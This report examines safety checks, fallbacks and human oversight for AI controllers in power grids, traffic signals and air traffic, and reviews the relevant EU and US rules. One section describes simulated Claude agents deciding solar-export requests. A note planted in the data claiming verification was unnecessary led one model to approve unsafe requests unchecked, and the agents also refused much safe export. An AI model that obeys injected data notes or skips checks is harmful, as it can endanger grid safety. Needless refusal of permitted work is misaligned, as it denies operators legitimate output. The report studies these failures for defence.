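Rafy tested it on a 14-node network, with a random generator in place of a language model. In 500 trials that simulated an attack, the generator made 421 unsafe proposals. A filter that searched for suspicious phrases let half of them through, while the twin blocked them all. The twin was guaranteed to do so because Rafy also used it to define which actions were unsafe.

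The more informative test gave the twin wrong data. When the lines could carry 20% less than the twin's records showed, it approved 30% of the unsafe actions. When the measured loads were off by up to 20%, it approved 5.6% of them. Rafy's twin also does not model voltage, so it could not have warned of a collapse like the one in Spain.

### Checking messages between agents

When several AI agents work in a chain, a program can also check the messages they pass to each other. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, simulated a rural network with three learned agents that forecast demand and solar and wind output, estimate voltages, and set batteries and renewable plants every 15 minutes. GridAnchor compares the agents' messages with measurements and a simplified model of the network. It replaces suspicious values, queries the later agents again and, if the final command still looks wrong,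 makes the smallest correction it can.

The researchers inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped locations and old messages. In one case, a unit error in the final command raised the voltage to 1.067 at the worst point, but with GridAnchor the same step ended at 1.043. Over 16 test days, the voltage was outside its limits in 0.07% of readings without protection and in none with GridAnchor.

Simpler methods did almost as well as GridAnchor. With the same procedure for correcting errors, a conventional test for bad measurements left only 0.0002% of readings outside the limits. A filter that checked only the final command also prevented every violation, but it wasted 50 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 33 for GridAnchor. GridAnchor mostly missed forecast errors at a single location and old messages that were consistent with one another.

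Only three of 257 errors inserted into the forecasts and voltage estimates led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the last agent's commands. At least in this system, an owner who can add only one check should put it on the final command.

### When the agent and the check share false data

A digital twin cannot catch an error if it uses the same wrong data as the agent. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured how often this happens on a simulated local network with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. The study tested 1,654 requests to let solar installations export more power, and counted a request as unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere above 1.05. All the checks had access to the same data, and a simulation hidden from them determined what would really happen.

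Xia's own check also uses readings from up to four customers' electricity meters, which reach the grid company by a separate route. It selects the meters where the voltage should rise most and adds the predicted rise to each reading. For example, if the shared estimate is 1.035 and the predicted rise is 0.012, the twin calculates 1.047 and approves the request. But if the meter reads 1.043, the check calculates 1.055 and rejects it. In a further step, the check carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

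| Check | Unsafe requests approved, falsified telemetry | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase records | Safe requests refused, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin with tests for bad data | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Twin and independent meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Twin, independent meters and trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

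Larger safety margins were a poor solution because the margin that helped most against falsified telemetry also refused every safe request. The meters worked much better, but only when the check used their four readings directly. Xia also tried feeding those readings into the state estimate. With both methods set to refuse about a tenth of safe requests, checks based on the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests under falsified telemetry, while the direct check approved 8%. The estimate blended the meters' correct readings with the falsified telemetry, so it moved only about a sixth of the way back towards the true state.

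The phase records were wrong even though no attacker was involved. Local networks have three sets of wires, called phases, and many small solar installations connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase for an installation, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wires. The meters help less here because the grid company uses the same records to tell which phase each meter is on. The trial step helps because it tests the twin's prediction directly.

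Xia then let a simulated attacker adapt to the check, and 20% of unsafe requests got through. An earlier version of the check had approved 87%, because part of its prediction depended on the falsified telemetry. Xia replaced that telemetry with the operator's own settings.

The meter check refused 22% of the safe requests in the study, which deliberately used only requests close to the limit. It refused 56% of the safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end 0.75% to 1% below it. Reading the meters takes minutes, so the method suits planned changes but not fast regulation. The results come from one simulated network that did not change over time.

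### What the Claude agents did

Xia also had three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on such requests. The models could run the state estimate and the twin, read meters and make a trial step. With falsified telemetry and no enforced check, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, while a simple script that trusted the estimate caused a violation every time. The models usually read the meters without being told to, noticed that the voltages were higher than estimated, and then reduced, refused or escalated the request.

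The models' caution was easier to defeat than an enforced check. When the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When the phase records were wrong, Haiku caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet one and Opus none. With the checking rules stated in the prompt, Haiku caused one, Sonnet four and Opus two, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

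When Xia applied the enforced check to the agents' original decisions, the check removed seven of their eight violations and added none. The agents had already been more cautious than necessary, carrying out only 68% to 76% of the extra export requested when it was safe. The check allowed 96% when the trusting script made the requests.

In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could use the check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, even when the note was present. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. They went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, again within the range of chance, and nearly all came from actions that the check had wrongly approved. But a script that never used the check voluntarily caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory. For careful agents, improving the check therefore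 matters more than requiring its use. The requirement protects against an agent that stops being careful, perhaps after an update.

### Fallback modes and how to test them

Blocking an action leaves the network in its current state, which may not stay safe for long. If the controller keeps proposing bad actions or stops working, the network needs a fallback. As with the Boeing 777, the main controller has to keep the network in a condition that the fallback can handle.

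A microgrid can fall back to islanding, which means disconnecting from the main grid and supplying its own customers. Suppose it uses 5 MW, generates 2 MW and imports the other 3 MW. If its battery can supply only 1.5 MW when it islands, the microgrid has to disconnect 1.5 MW of demand at once or fail. A learned controller that empties the battery every evening to sell power at high prices can stay within every voltage limit and still make islanding impossible. The switch therefore has to monitor the battery's charge as well as the voltage.

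Engineers can first test islanding in simulation. In Damare and colleagues' tests with solar panels and a diesel generator, the droop controller brought the islanded microgrid to its target voltage in all 100 runs, taking 0.11 seconds on average. Engineers can then open the real connection on purpose and record voltage and frequency until the microgrid reconnects. These tests need to cover more than noon with a full battery, because the hardest case may be a winter evening after the microgrid has been selling power from its battery.

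Traffic signals can fall back to a fixed plan stored in the cabinet at each junction. Technicians can test this by unplugging the data connection and checking that the right plan starts and that neighbouring junctions' clocks agree. They should also run this test in heavy traffic, when the fixed plan may not keep up. If 660 cars an hour arrive at an approach and the learned controller gets them all through but the fixed plan only 600, the queue under the fixed plan grows by one car a minute. A 100-metre lane then fills in about 15 minutes, so the city needs a way to limit the traffic entering the area before then.

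In air traffic, the fallback is to accept fewer aircraft. For example, if a controller can handle 12 aircraft at a time with an AI tool and eight without it, and each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector, the sector can accept 48 aircraft an hour with the tool but only 32 without it. If the tool fails when the sector is full, the sector will hold more than eight aircraft for the next 15 minutes, even if the flow is cut to 32 an hour immediately. The excess will last longer if flights already on their way cannot be held elsewhere.

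An air navigation provider can rehearse the failure of an AI tool by switching the tool off at the busiest moment of a simulation. If air traffic controllers can safely handle only ten aircraft without it until the flow of traffic falls, the sector's limit should be ten even when the tool is working.

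## What human operators can and cannot supervise

Companies that introduce AI controllers usually count on a person to catch what the automatic checks miss. People can do this well for a day-ahead schedule but not at all for a relay. For tasks in between, their success depends on how much time they have, how many decisions they have to make at once and how closely they were following the system before something went wrong.

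### Three kinds of oversight

Under approval, a machine cannot act until a person agrees to the action. Under monitoring, it acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. Under limit-setting, a person decides in advance what the machine may do and reviews the results later. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop".

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match these modes, plus full automation, to kinds of work in critical infrastructure:

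| Mode | Work they consider it suitable for |
|---|---|
| Full automation within preset limits | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping electrical cascades |
| Monitoring | Steady operation, predicting maintenance needs |
| Approval | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network |
| Limit-setting ("human in command") | Crises and disaster recovery |

They also assign modes by sector, but for robots, drones and vehicles, not control rooms. They recommend monitoring or approval for robots that inspect power lines, and limit-setting during large outages. They recommend monitoring for driverless vehicles and drones in routine operation, and approval or limit-setting in emergencies. Hospital robots need approval by default, while robots in space run mostly on their own.

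These assignments are the researchers' judgement, based on laws, standards and earlier studies, and no trial has tested them. Human approval suits the restoration of a high-voltage grid, which takes hours and where one switching error can black out a region again. It suits road emergencies less well. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A system that changes from monitoring to approval in unusual conditions adds delays when events are moving faster.

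### How much time a person has

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. By then, a protection system has disconnected a damaged line. Understanding a situation takes far longer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

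| Task | Time available | Can a person approve each action? | Can a person interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a line after a short circuit | 0.1 seconds | No | No |
| Stop conflicting green lights | 0.5 seconds | No | No |
| Replace lost power through governors | Seconds | No | No |
| Avoid a mid-air collision with TCAS | 35 seconds | Only the pilots | Only the pilots |
| Stop a voltage rise like Spain's in 2025 | 90 seconds | No | Only at the start |
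| Separate two jets flying head-on, 80 miles apart | 5 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Relieve an overloaded line | 10 to 15 minutes | Yes, if the operator has followed events | Yes, if the operator has followed events |
| Retime a district's traffic lights | 15 to 20 minutes | Yes, with enough staff | Yes |
| Schedule the next day's power plants | Hours | Yes | Yes |

Approval is physically impossible in the first three rows. Limit-setting is possible in all of them, because it happens beforehand.

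The times in the table overstate what an operator really has, because an action takes time to work. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use a measure called the Last Time To Decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a power plant needs eight minutes to change its output. The operator then has seven minutes to decide. If noticing the request takes one minute and reviewing it takes three, the operator has time to handle one other three-minute request first, but not two. An operator who first needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid will be too late even if no other requests are waiting.

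### How many decisions a person can review

Suppose 100 controllers each ask for approval once an hour, and a careful review takes three minutes. The reviews add up to

100 × 3 / 60 = 5 hours of work per hour

This keeps five people busy without breaks. Five would still be too few, because requests arrive irregularly and the queue would never clear for long. If arrivals and review times vary at random as standard queueing theory assumes, a request waits nearly two minutes on average with six reviewers and about half a minute with seven.

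If a disturbance multiplied the requests by ten, handling them would require 50 people. Six people on duty could handle two requests a minute while almost 17 arrived. After 15 minutes, 220 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost two hours. The six could try to keep up by spending 22 seconds on each request instead of three minutes, but the record would still list every action as approved by a person.

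Operators in Beijing's Chaoyang district would reach this limit on an ordinary day if they had to approve every change to the traffic lights. The software completes a round of 62 junctions every 15 to 20 minutes. If it proposed a change at every junction and a person spent three minutes on each, one round would take 186 minutes of work, so the city would need at least ten people approving timings without a break.

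A company can reduce operators' workload by requiring approval only for actions that exceed preset limits. If nine out of ten actions stay within the limits, the 100 controllers need half an operator's time on a normal day and five operators in the disturbance. But disturbances push more actions over the limits, so the share that needs approval will probably rise along with the number of requests. Controllers can also combine related actions into one plan, so that the operator makes one larger decision instead of many small ones.

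Limit-setting also has a capacity problem, though it shows up later. Suppose the 100 controllers each act on their own once an hour, one action in 500 is wrong, and a reviewer checks a random 5% of the log. The reviewer will come across a wrong action about once every four days, during which the controllers will have made about 20. This may be acceptable if the errors are green lights that are a few seconds too short, but it does not protect against an error that can cause a blackout the first time it happens.

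### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Monitoring is harder than it looks, although it seems to avoid the staffing problem because one person can watch many controllers as long as they work well. Bainbridge explained the difficulty in 1983, writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits long before learned controllers. Her argument applies to any automation because it concerns the people who supervise it.

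Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them by automating what they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate, often without much thought about how to support that work. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Experiments in the 1940s showed that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

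Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and makes it oscillate. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned while running it by hand, but later generations will not.

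An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a voltage regulator may add more and more reactive power to keep the voltage up in a weakening part of the grid. The voltage looks normal until the regulator reaches its limit, and the operator then takes over a grid with no reserve left. Operators should therefore see how much of its capacity a controller is using as well as the result.

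In Bainbridge's view, operators cannot fully check a computer's decisions, because companies install the computer to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. At best, operators can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If they have to follow the details, she argued, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The two programs that took the NATS exam illustrate the choice. Hawk used techniques that the instructors recognised, while Falcon found efficient routes that were less orderly.

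### What experiments show about taking over

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested takeovers from automation in simulated air traffic control. In the experiment, 204 students each handled 30 conflicts between aircraft over an hour and a half. The automation resolved conflicts by itself for half of the students, while for the others it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to decide what to do. Both versions missed the same six conflicts.

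Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the simpler aid to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, which means about two-thirds of the students with the simpler aid were faster than the average student with the more powerful automation. Two jets flying head-on would get more than three miles closer in 12 seconds, and the standard separation is five miles. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and the students with the simpler aid raised more false alarms.

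The usual explanation for slower reactions is that people lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, when a machine does the work. This is plausible, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate link between awareness and performance. But Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, so the slower reactions could have other causes, such as misplaced trust.

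Students in a simulator are a poor substitute for professionals, whose years of training could make the real delay shorter. The delay could also be longer, because the automation failed about once every 15 minutes, which must have kept the students more alert than an operator who has not seen a failure for a year and no longer expects one.

An earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found the same pattern across several kinds of work. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people worse at coping when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning used results from a realistic process-control scenario to dispute that the effect applies to complex real workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*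 (2020) that the scenario had not properly tested it. Laboratory evidence for the effect is fairly strong, but its size in a real control room is unknown.

Giving operators a simple aid alongside a powerful one could help if the simple aid keeps working when the powerful one fails, but could do harm if both fail, according to *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), which is also based on simulated air traffic control. An owner who adds a simple aid should therefore check that it doesn't use the same data and software as the powerful one.

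### Trusting advice too much and too little

A person who approves actions can err by accepting a bad proposal or by rejecting a good one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors among 1,592 members of the public and among cadets at the US Military Academy, all of whom made decisions with AI advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

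The harm done by rejecting good proposals is easy to overlook. In an invented example, an AI adviser is right 98% of the time, and an operator catches half of its errors but also rejects 5% of its correct proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, the operator prevents ten wrong actions and blocks 49 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong action can cause a blackout and blocking a right one only wastes some fuel, but not if both do about the same harm.

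People seem to rely on AI most heavily where they most need to doubt it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but no more accurate when it was wrong. Breaking the question into smaller parts without showing the model's answer avoided this imbalance but hardly improved accuracy.

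Neither experiment took place in a control room, where operators know their network and have other instruments to consult. The results are still a reason not to count a person's approval as an independent check. If operators tend to err when the adviser does, their approval adds little protection, just as a backup adds little if it has the same design fault as the controller.

### Who keeps their skills

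In *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, Wiggins, Auton and colleagues (2024) tested 21 working grid operators in Australia and New Zealand twice, a year apart. The operators had to find faults in network diagrams, pick out an alarm from a list and decide which information mattered in an outage. The researchers then looked for what predicted the second year's scores.

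| Factor, in the order the researchers added it | Extra share of the differences explained |
|---|---|
| Years of experience | 2% |
| Score the year before | 21% |
| How recently the operator had formal training | 4% |
| How exciting the operator found the job | 28% |

Years of experience made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, a grid company can't assume its veterans will stay sharp while a machine does most of the work. The result for excitement fits Bainbridge's worry about jobs that combine boredom with great responsibility.

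The study used only 21 people for a calculation with four factors, so the percentages could change a lot in a larger group. The operators also rated their excitement in the second year, and people who are good at a job may enjoy it more. The study did not compare operators with and without AI. Its results give companies a reason to retest their operators every year, but do not prove that a more exciting job would preserve their skills.

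### The silent alarm failure of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which involved no AI, cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It shows what happens when operators lose information without knowing it.

At 14:14, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stopped working. The operators got no warning of this, and their screens showed no new alarms, just as when nothing was wrong. The main computer that ran the software failed at 14:41. The stalled alarm program moved to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians received automatic messages about the computer failures and restarted both computers at 15:08, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

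Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. People from neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the lines, but the operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm a problem. No operator told the technicians that the system seemed seriously faulty until 15:42. At 16:05 another important line overloaded and disconnected, and the cascade soon spread far beyond Ohio.

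The American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented it. The operators therefore had an hour after the first of the three lines disconnected, far longer than the Spanish operators had in 2025. They had the authority to cut demand but did not know that they needed to.

The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second view, could not help much because its state estimator was not working for most of the afternoon. This was partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

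A simple remedy is to have the alarm system send itself a test alarm every minute and have a separate device sound a buzzer if the test doesn't arrive. This would have revealed the failure within a minute or so instead of after 88 minutes. These tests would not be enough for a learned alarm filter like the one in Shenzhen, which could pass every test alarm and still hide a real one that it misjudged. To catch such errors, someone has to check a sample of the alarms the filter removed.

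### Controllers that warn before they fail

An operator can't watch everything for hours, but could take over in time if the controller gave a warning. The 2021 round of RTE's grid competition tested this idea by requiring controllers to give such warnings. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

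To stop controllers from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave the simulated operator an attention budget of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the operator regained 1.5 points a day. A controller that had used up the budget could not send an alarm.

The best controller kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks and gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures. In the other three, its alarm came only 10 minutes ahead, too late to count. Most of these three followed a sudden attack on a major line, which no controller could have foreseen. The runner-up gave a valid warning in four of eight failures.

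The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the runs, and warned of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, because the controller may then have prevented the failure. But an operator who gets about ten alarms for every failure may start to ignore them. A company with 100 such controllers would get about 63 alarms a day.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule warned correctly in 14 of 24 runs with a controller that never acts, and in 10 with one that searches for remedies in simulation. Adding N-1 simulations to the rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. A better controller solves the problems that are easy to recognise, so the remaining failures are harder to predict. Operators therefore get less warning when they supervise a controller that needs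 help less often, which is a new form of Bainbridge's argument.

In the competition, the alarms went to a formula instead of a human operator. The results show that controllers can predict some of their own failures, but they don't show whether people could use the 35 minutes to save the grid.

### Options instead of one answer

Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that GridOptions, the control-room tool that presents evidence for and against several options, searches for options that differ from one another. The options also balance several goals, such as cost and the number of switching operations required. Comparing them should help operators use their own knowledge, for example that a crew is working near one of the lines.

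No published trial with operators has yet shown that GridOptions improves their decisions. There is reason for caution because, in the experiment where people saw an AI model's two most likely answers, having a choice did not help when both answers were wrong. But those people did not see the evidence for and against each answer, so the experiment does not settle whether GridOptions helps. Either way, operators should be able to enter their own options and test them in the same simulator.

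### Learning together

AI4REALNET is a European project (October 2023 to March 2027) with a budget of about €4 million that develops AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. One of its ideas is joint learning, in which the operator learns what the assistant can do and the assistant learns from the operator's choices. In one proposed use, an assistant would predict when an air traffic supervisor should split a busy sector in two. Supervisors currently make this decision without integrated support.

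Joint learning could make an assistant's proposals more practical, but it could also teach the assistant to propose whatever operators accept. If operators routinely accept a familiar but poor remedy, the assistant will propose it more often. Developers can guard against this by scoring proposals on how they affected the grid as well as on whether the operator accepted them.

So far the project has produced software and test methods rather than evidence about operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report on the year to September 2025, lists 62 measures, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring workload and trust, but no results from trials with operators. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents a tool that predicts when the AI agent will fail, and a plan to bring the project's components together at RTE in April 2026. Mussi and colleagues, who also work on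 the project, acknowledge that real examples of joint learning remain limited.

*German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* notes that there is no standard method for testing whether assistance systems help grid operators. Without one, grid companies will struggle to compare products or tell whether an update has made operators' work harder.

### Regular manual running

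Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, but did not test the idea. At half an hour a shift and 200 shifts a year, each operator would get 100 hours of practice. Such practice is feasible for traffic lights and for a quiet air traffic sector, but less feasible where manual control would be too slow for the system, as with frequency regulation.

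Practice in quiet periods doesn't prepare operators for busy ones, so they also need simulators. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

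Another approach is to give operators more to do when their attention drops. The European MINIMA project, described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Evaluation Results*, measured air traffic controllers' brain activity while they supervised highly automated arrivals, and gave them tasks according to their state. Such a system needs a signal that reliably predicts poor performance. Griffiths and colleagues found that students resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt more fatigued or overloaded than usual. But the study did not reproduce the team's earlier findings on fatigue and trust, so self-reported states are not yet a reliable signal.

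### A test of meaningful oversight

A person's oversight is meaningful only if that person could change the outcome, which takes information, time, authority, competence and a workable fallback. The European Union's AI Act requires several of these, and an owner can test all five in practice. If each were present in 90% of disturbances, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about 59%.

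To test whether operators get the information they need, engineers can freeze a data feed or silence an alarm during an exercise and measure how long the operators take to notice. FirstEnergy's operators would have failed this test, however skilled they were. Operators also need some measurements that don't pass through the AI system. Otherwise, they can only check its conclusions against data that the system itself supplies.

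To check whether operators have enough time to review requests, the owner adds up how long they need to notice a request, finish earlier ones and review it, using the number of requests expected in a severe disturbance. If the total exceeds the time available for the decision, approval will either come too late or become a formality. The owner then has to hire more people, reduce the number of requests or rely on preset limits.

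Operators have authority when they may stop the controller without asking a manager and everyone knows whose command to follow. The pilots over Überlingen had two sources of commands and no clear rule for choosing between them. Operators also need to know that they will not be punished for a reasonable intervention that turns out to be unnecessary. If a company records every minute of delay after an override, but not the failures that overrides prevented, its operators learn not to intervene.

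The owner can test operators' competence by giving them both good and wrong proposals in a simulator and counting how many of each they reject. A long record of approvals isn't evidence of competence, because it looks the same whether the AI was always right or nobody was reading. Bainbridge warned that planting failures in live operation would destroy operators' trust in the system, so the simulator is the better place for these tests. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training air traffic controllers in what AI agents do well and badly, and protecting the controllers' own expertise.

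The fallback has to keep the network safe for as long as the takeover lasts. If an air traffic sector holds more aircraft than its controller can handle without the AI tool, the controller cannot safely switch the tool off.

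## Rules, standards and the records operators must keep

Regulators wrote most of the rules for power grids, air traffic and traffic signals before AI reached control rooms, so those rules apply to people and equipment of any kind. Newer rules deal with AI directly, but in December 2026 most of them were still proposals, advice or obligations that had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Whom it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
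|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in electricity and road traffic | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| European specifications for AI in aviation | Makers and users of aviation equipment | Proposed |
| North American grid reliability standards | Grid companies and power plant owners | Binding, but not specific to AI |
| Alert on data-centre loads | Grid companies and planners | They had to reply, but not to act |
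| FAA roadmap for AI | American aviation | A plan, not a rule |
| Guidance on AI in industrial control | Owners of critical infrastructure | Advice |
| New York's order on AI | The state's electricity, gas and water companies | Binding, but only requires disclosure |

### When AI counts as a safety component in Europe

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity.

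The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm to people or property. The company or authority that uses it must also have been formally identified as critical by its government. Software that only informs people or saves money doesn't count.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
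|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing itself |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasts demand, or warns operators of a likely outage |

In city traffic, whether a system is high-risk depends roughly on whether it acts or only advises. Signals like those in Beijing's Chaoyang district would be high-risk, but software like Google's Green Light, which suggests timings for engineers to enter, probably would not. In electricity, it is harder to tell which systems are high-risk, because the anomaly detector and the outage warning both leave the decision to an operator. An alarm filter like Shenzhen's could be classed either way.

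The Commission also excludes software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but considers the link to harm too indirect. However, many large failures spread through indirect links, which weakens this reasoning.

It may also fit badly with current law. Two months after the draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used only for efficiency or convenience is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid company could therefore follow the draft guidelines and still classify its AI wrongly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification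 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the draft, a system is also less likely to be classed as high-risk if it has a backup that could prevent the harm. This gives owners a reason to keep a conventional fallback. But it could exempt a learned controller from the Act's duties because it has a fallback that nobody has tested in heavy traffic or on a winter evening.

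Limiting the rule to critical companies leaves another gap. Suppose 50 small companies use the same learned controller, each to run 60 MW of batteries. Each company might be too small for its government to identify as critical, but one error in the controller could remove 3,000 MW at once, as much as continental Europe keeps in fast reserve.

### What the AI Act will require

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be aware that people tend to trust such systems too much. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

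Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act permits fully automated operation, without a person approving each action, and that oversight can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. A stop button would satisfy part of Article 14 even where nobody could use it in time, as would have been the case in the last 90 seconds before Spain's blackout.

Suppliers of AI for electricity and road traffic assess their own products. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. National authorities can later check a supplier's work and order corrections.

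These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that systems already in use on 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply, and this deadline would cover many cities' traffic lights.

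The exemption applies to a model of controller, including units installed later. If a supplier sells the first unit before December 2027, a private grid company could install a hundred more in 2029 without the high-risk duties applying, as long as the design stays the same. If retraining a controller counts as a significant change, suppliers have a reason to leave an old version in service instead of improving it. Otherwise, retraining could make a controller behave quite differently without anyone having to assess it again.

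### Why aviation follows its own rules

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aviation equipment. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with existing approval and enforcement. Aviation authorities already approve equipment before anyone uses it, and a second approval under another law could duplicate or contradict theirs.

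The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much it does without a person:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software that sorts old flight records |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Software that predicts congestion and suggests new routes |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under a person's oversight | A program that separates aircraft while an air traffic controller supervises |
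| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Air taxis that keep themselves apart |

The examples are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the AI Act's requirements. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to each part of aviation.

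EASA has so far proposed only a concept paper, which it describes as exploratory, for Level 3 and reinforcement learning. The policies that Aziz and Wei trained to keep air taxis apart would involve both, so a company that wanted to use them in Europe would have little settled guidance on what evidence to collect.

### American grid standards and the data-centre alert

In the United States, federal regulators approve NERC's reliability standards, and grid companies can face penalties for breaking them. The standards specify required results, such as how soon a control centre must correct its area control error, and require certified operators in the control room. A company that used a learned controller would have to meet the same limits and would remain responsible for any breach, but the standards contain no test for the controller itself.

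NERC's main recent action on AI concerns data centres as customers, not AI as a controller. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about what it calls computational loads: data centres, AI training sites and cryptocurrency mines. It was only the third such alert, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). Large groups of these loads had disconnected in ways that planning studies had not predicted, as in Virginia in 2024. The alert lists seven actions, which Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) describes in detail:

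| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Planners | List the data they need to model each site, including its protection settings and backup supply |
| Planners | Study how much of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and what happens if many sites disconnect together |
| Planners | Repeat reliability studies when a site grows, changes its settings or changes its use |
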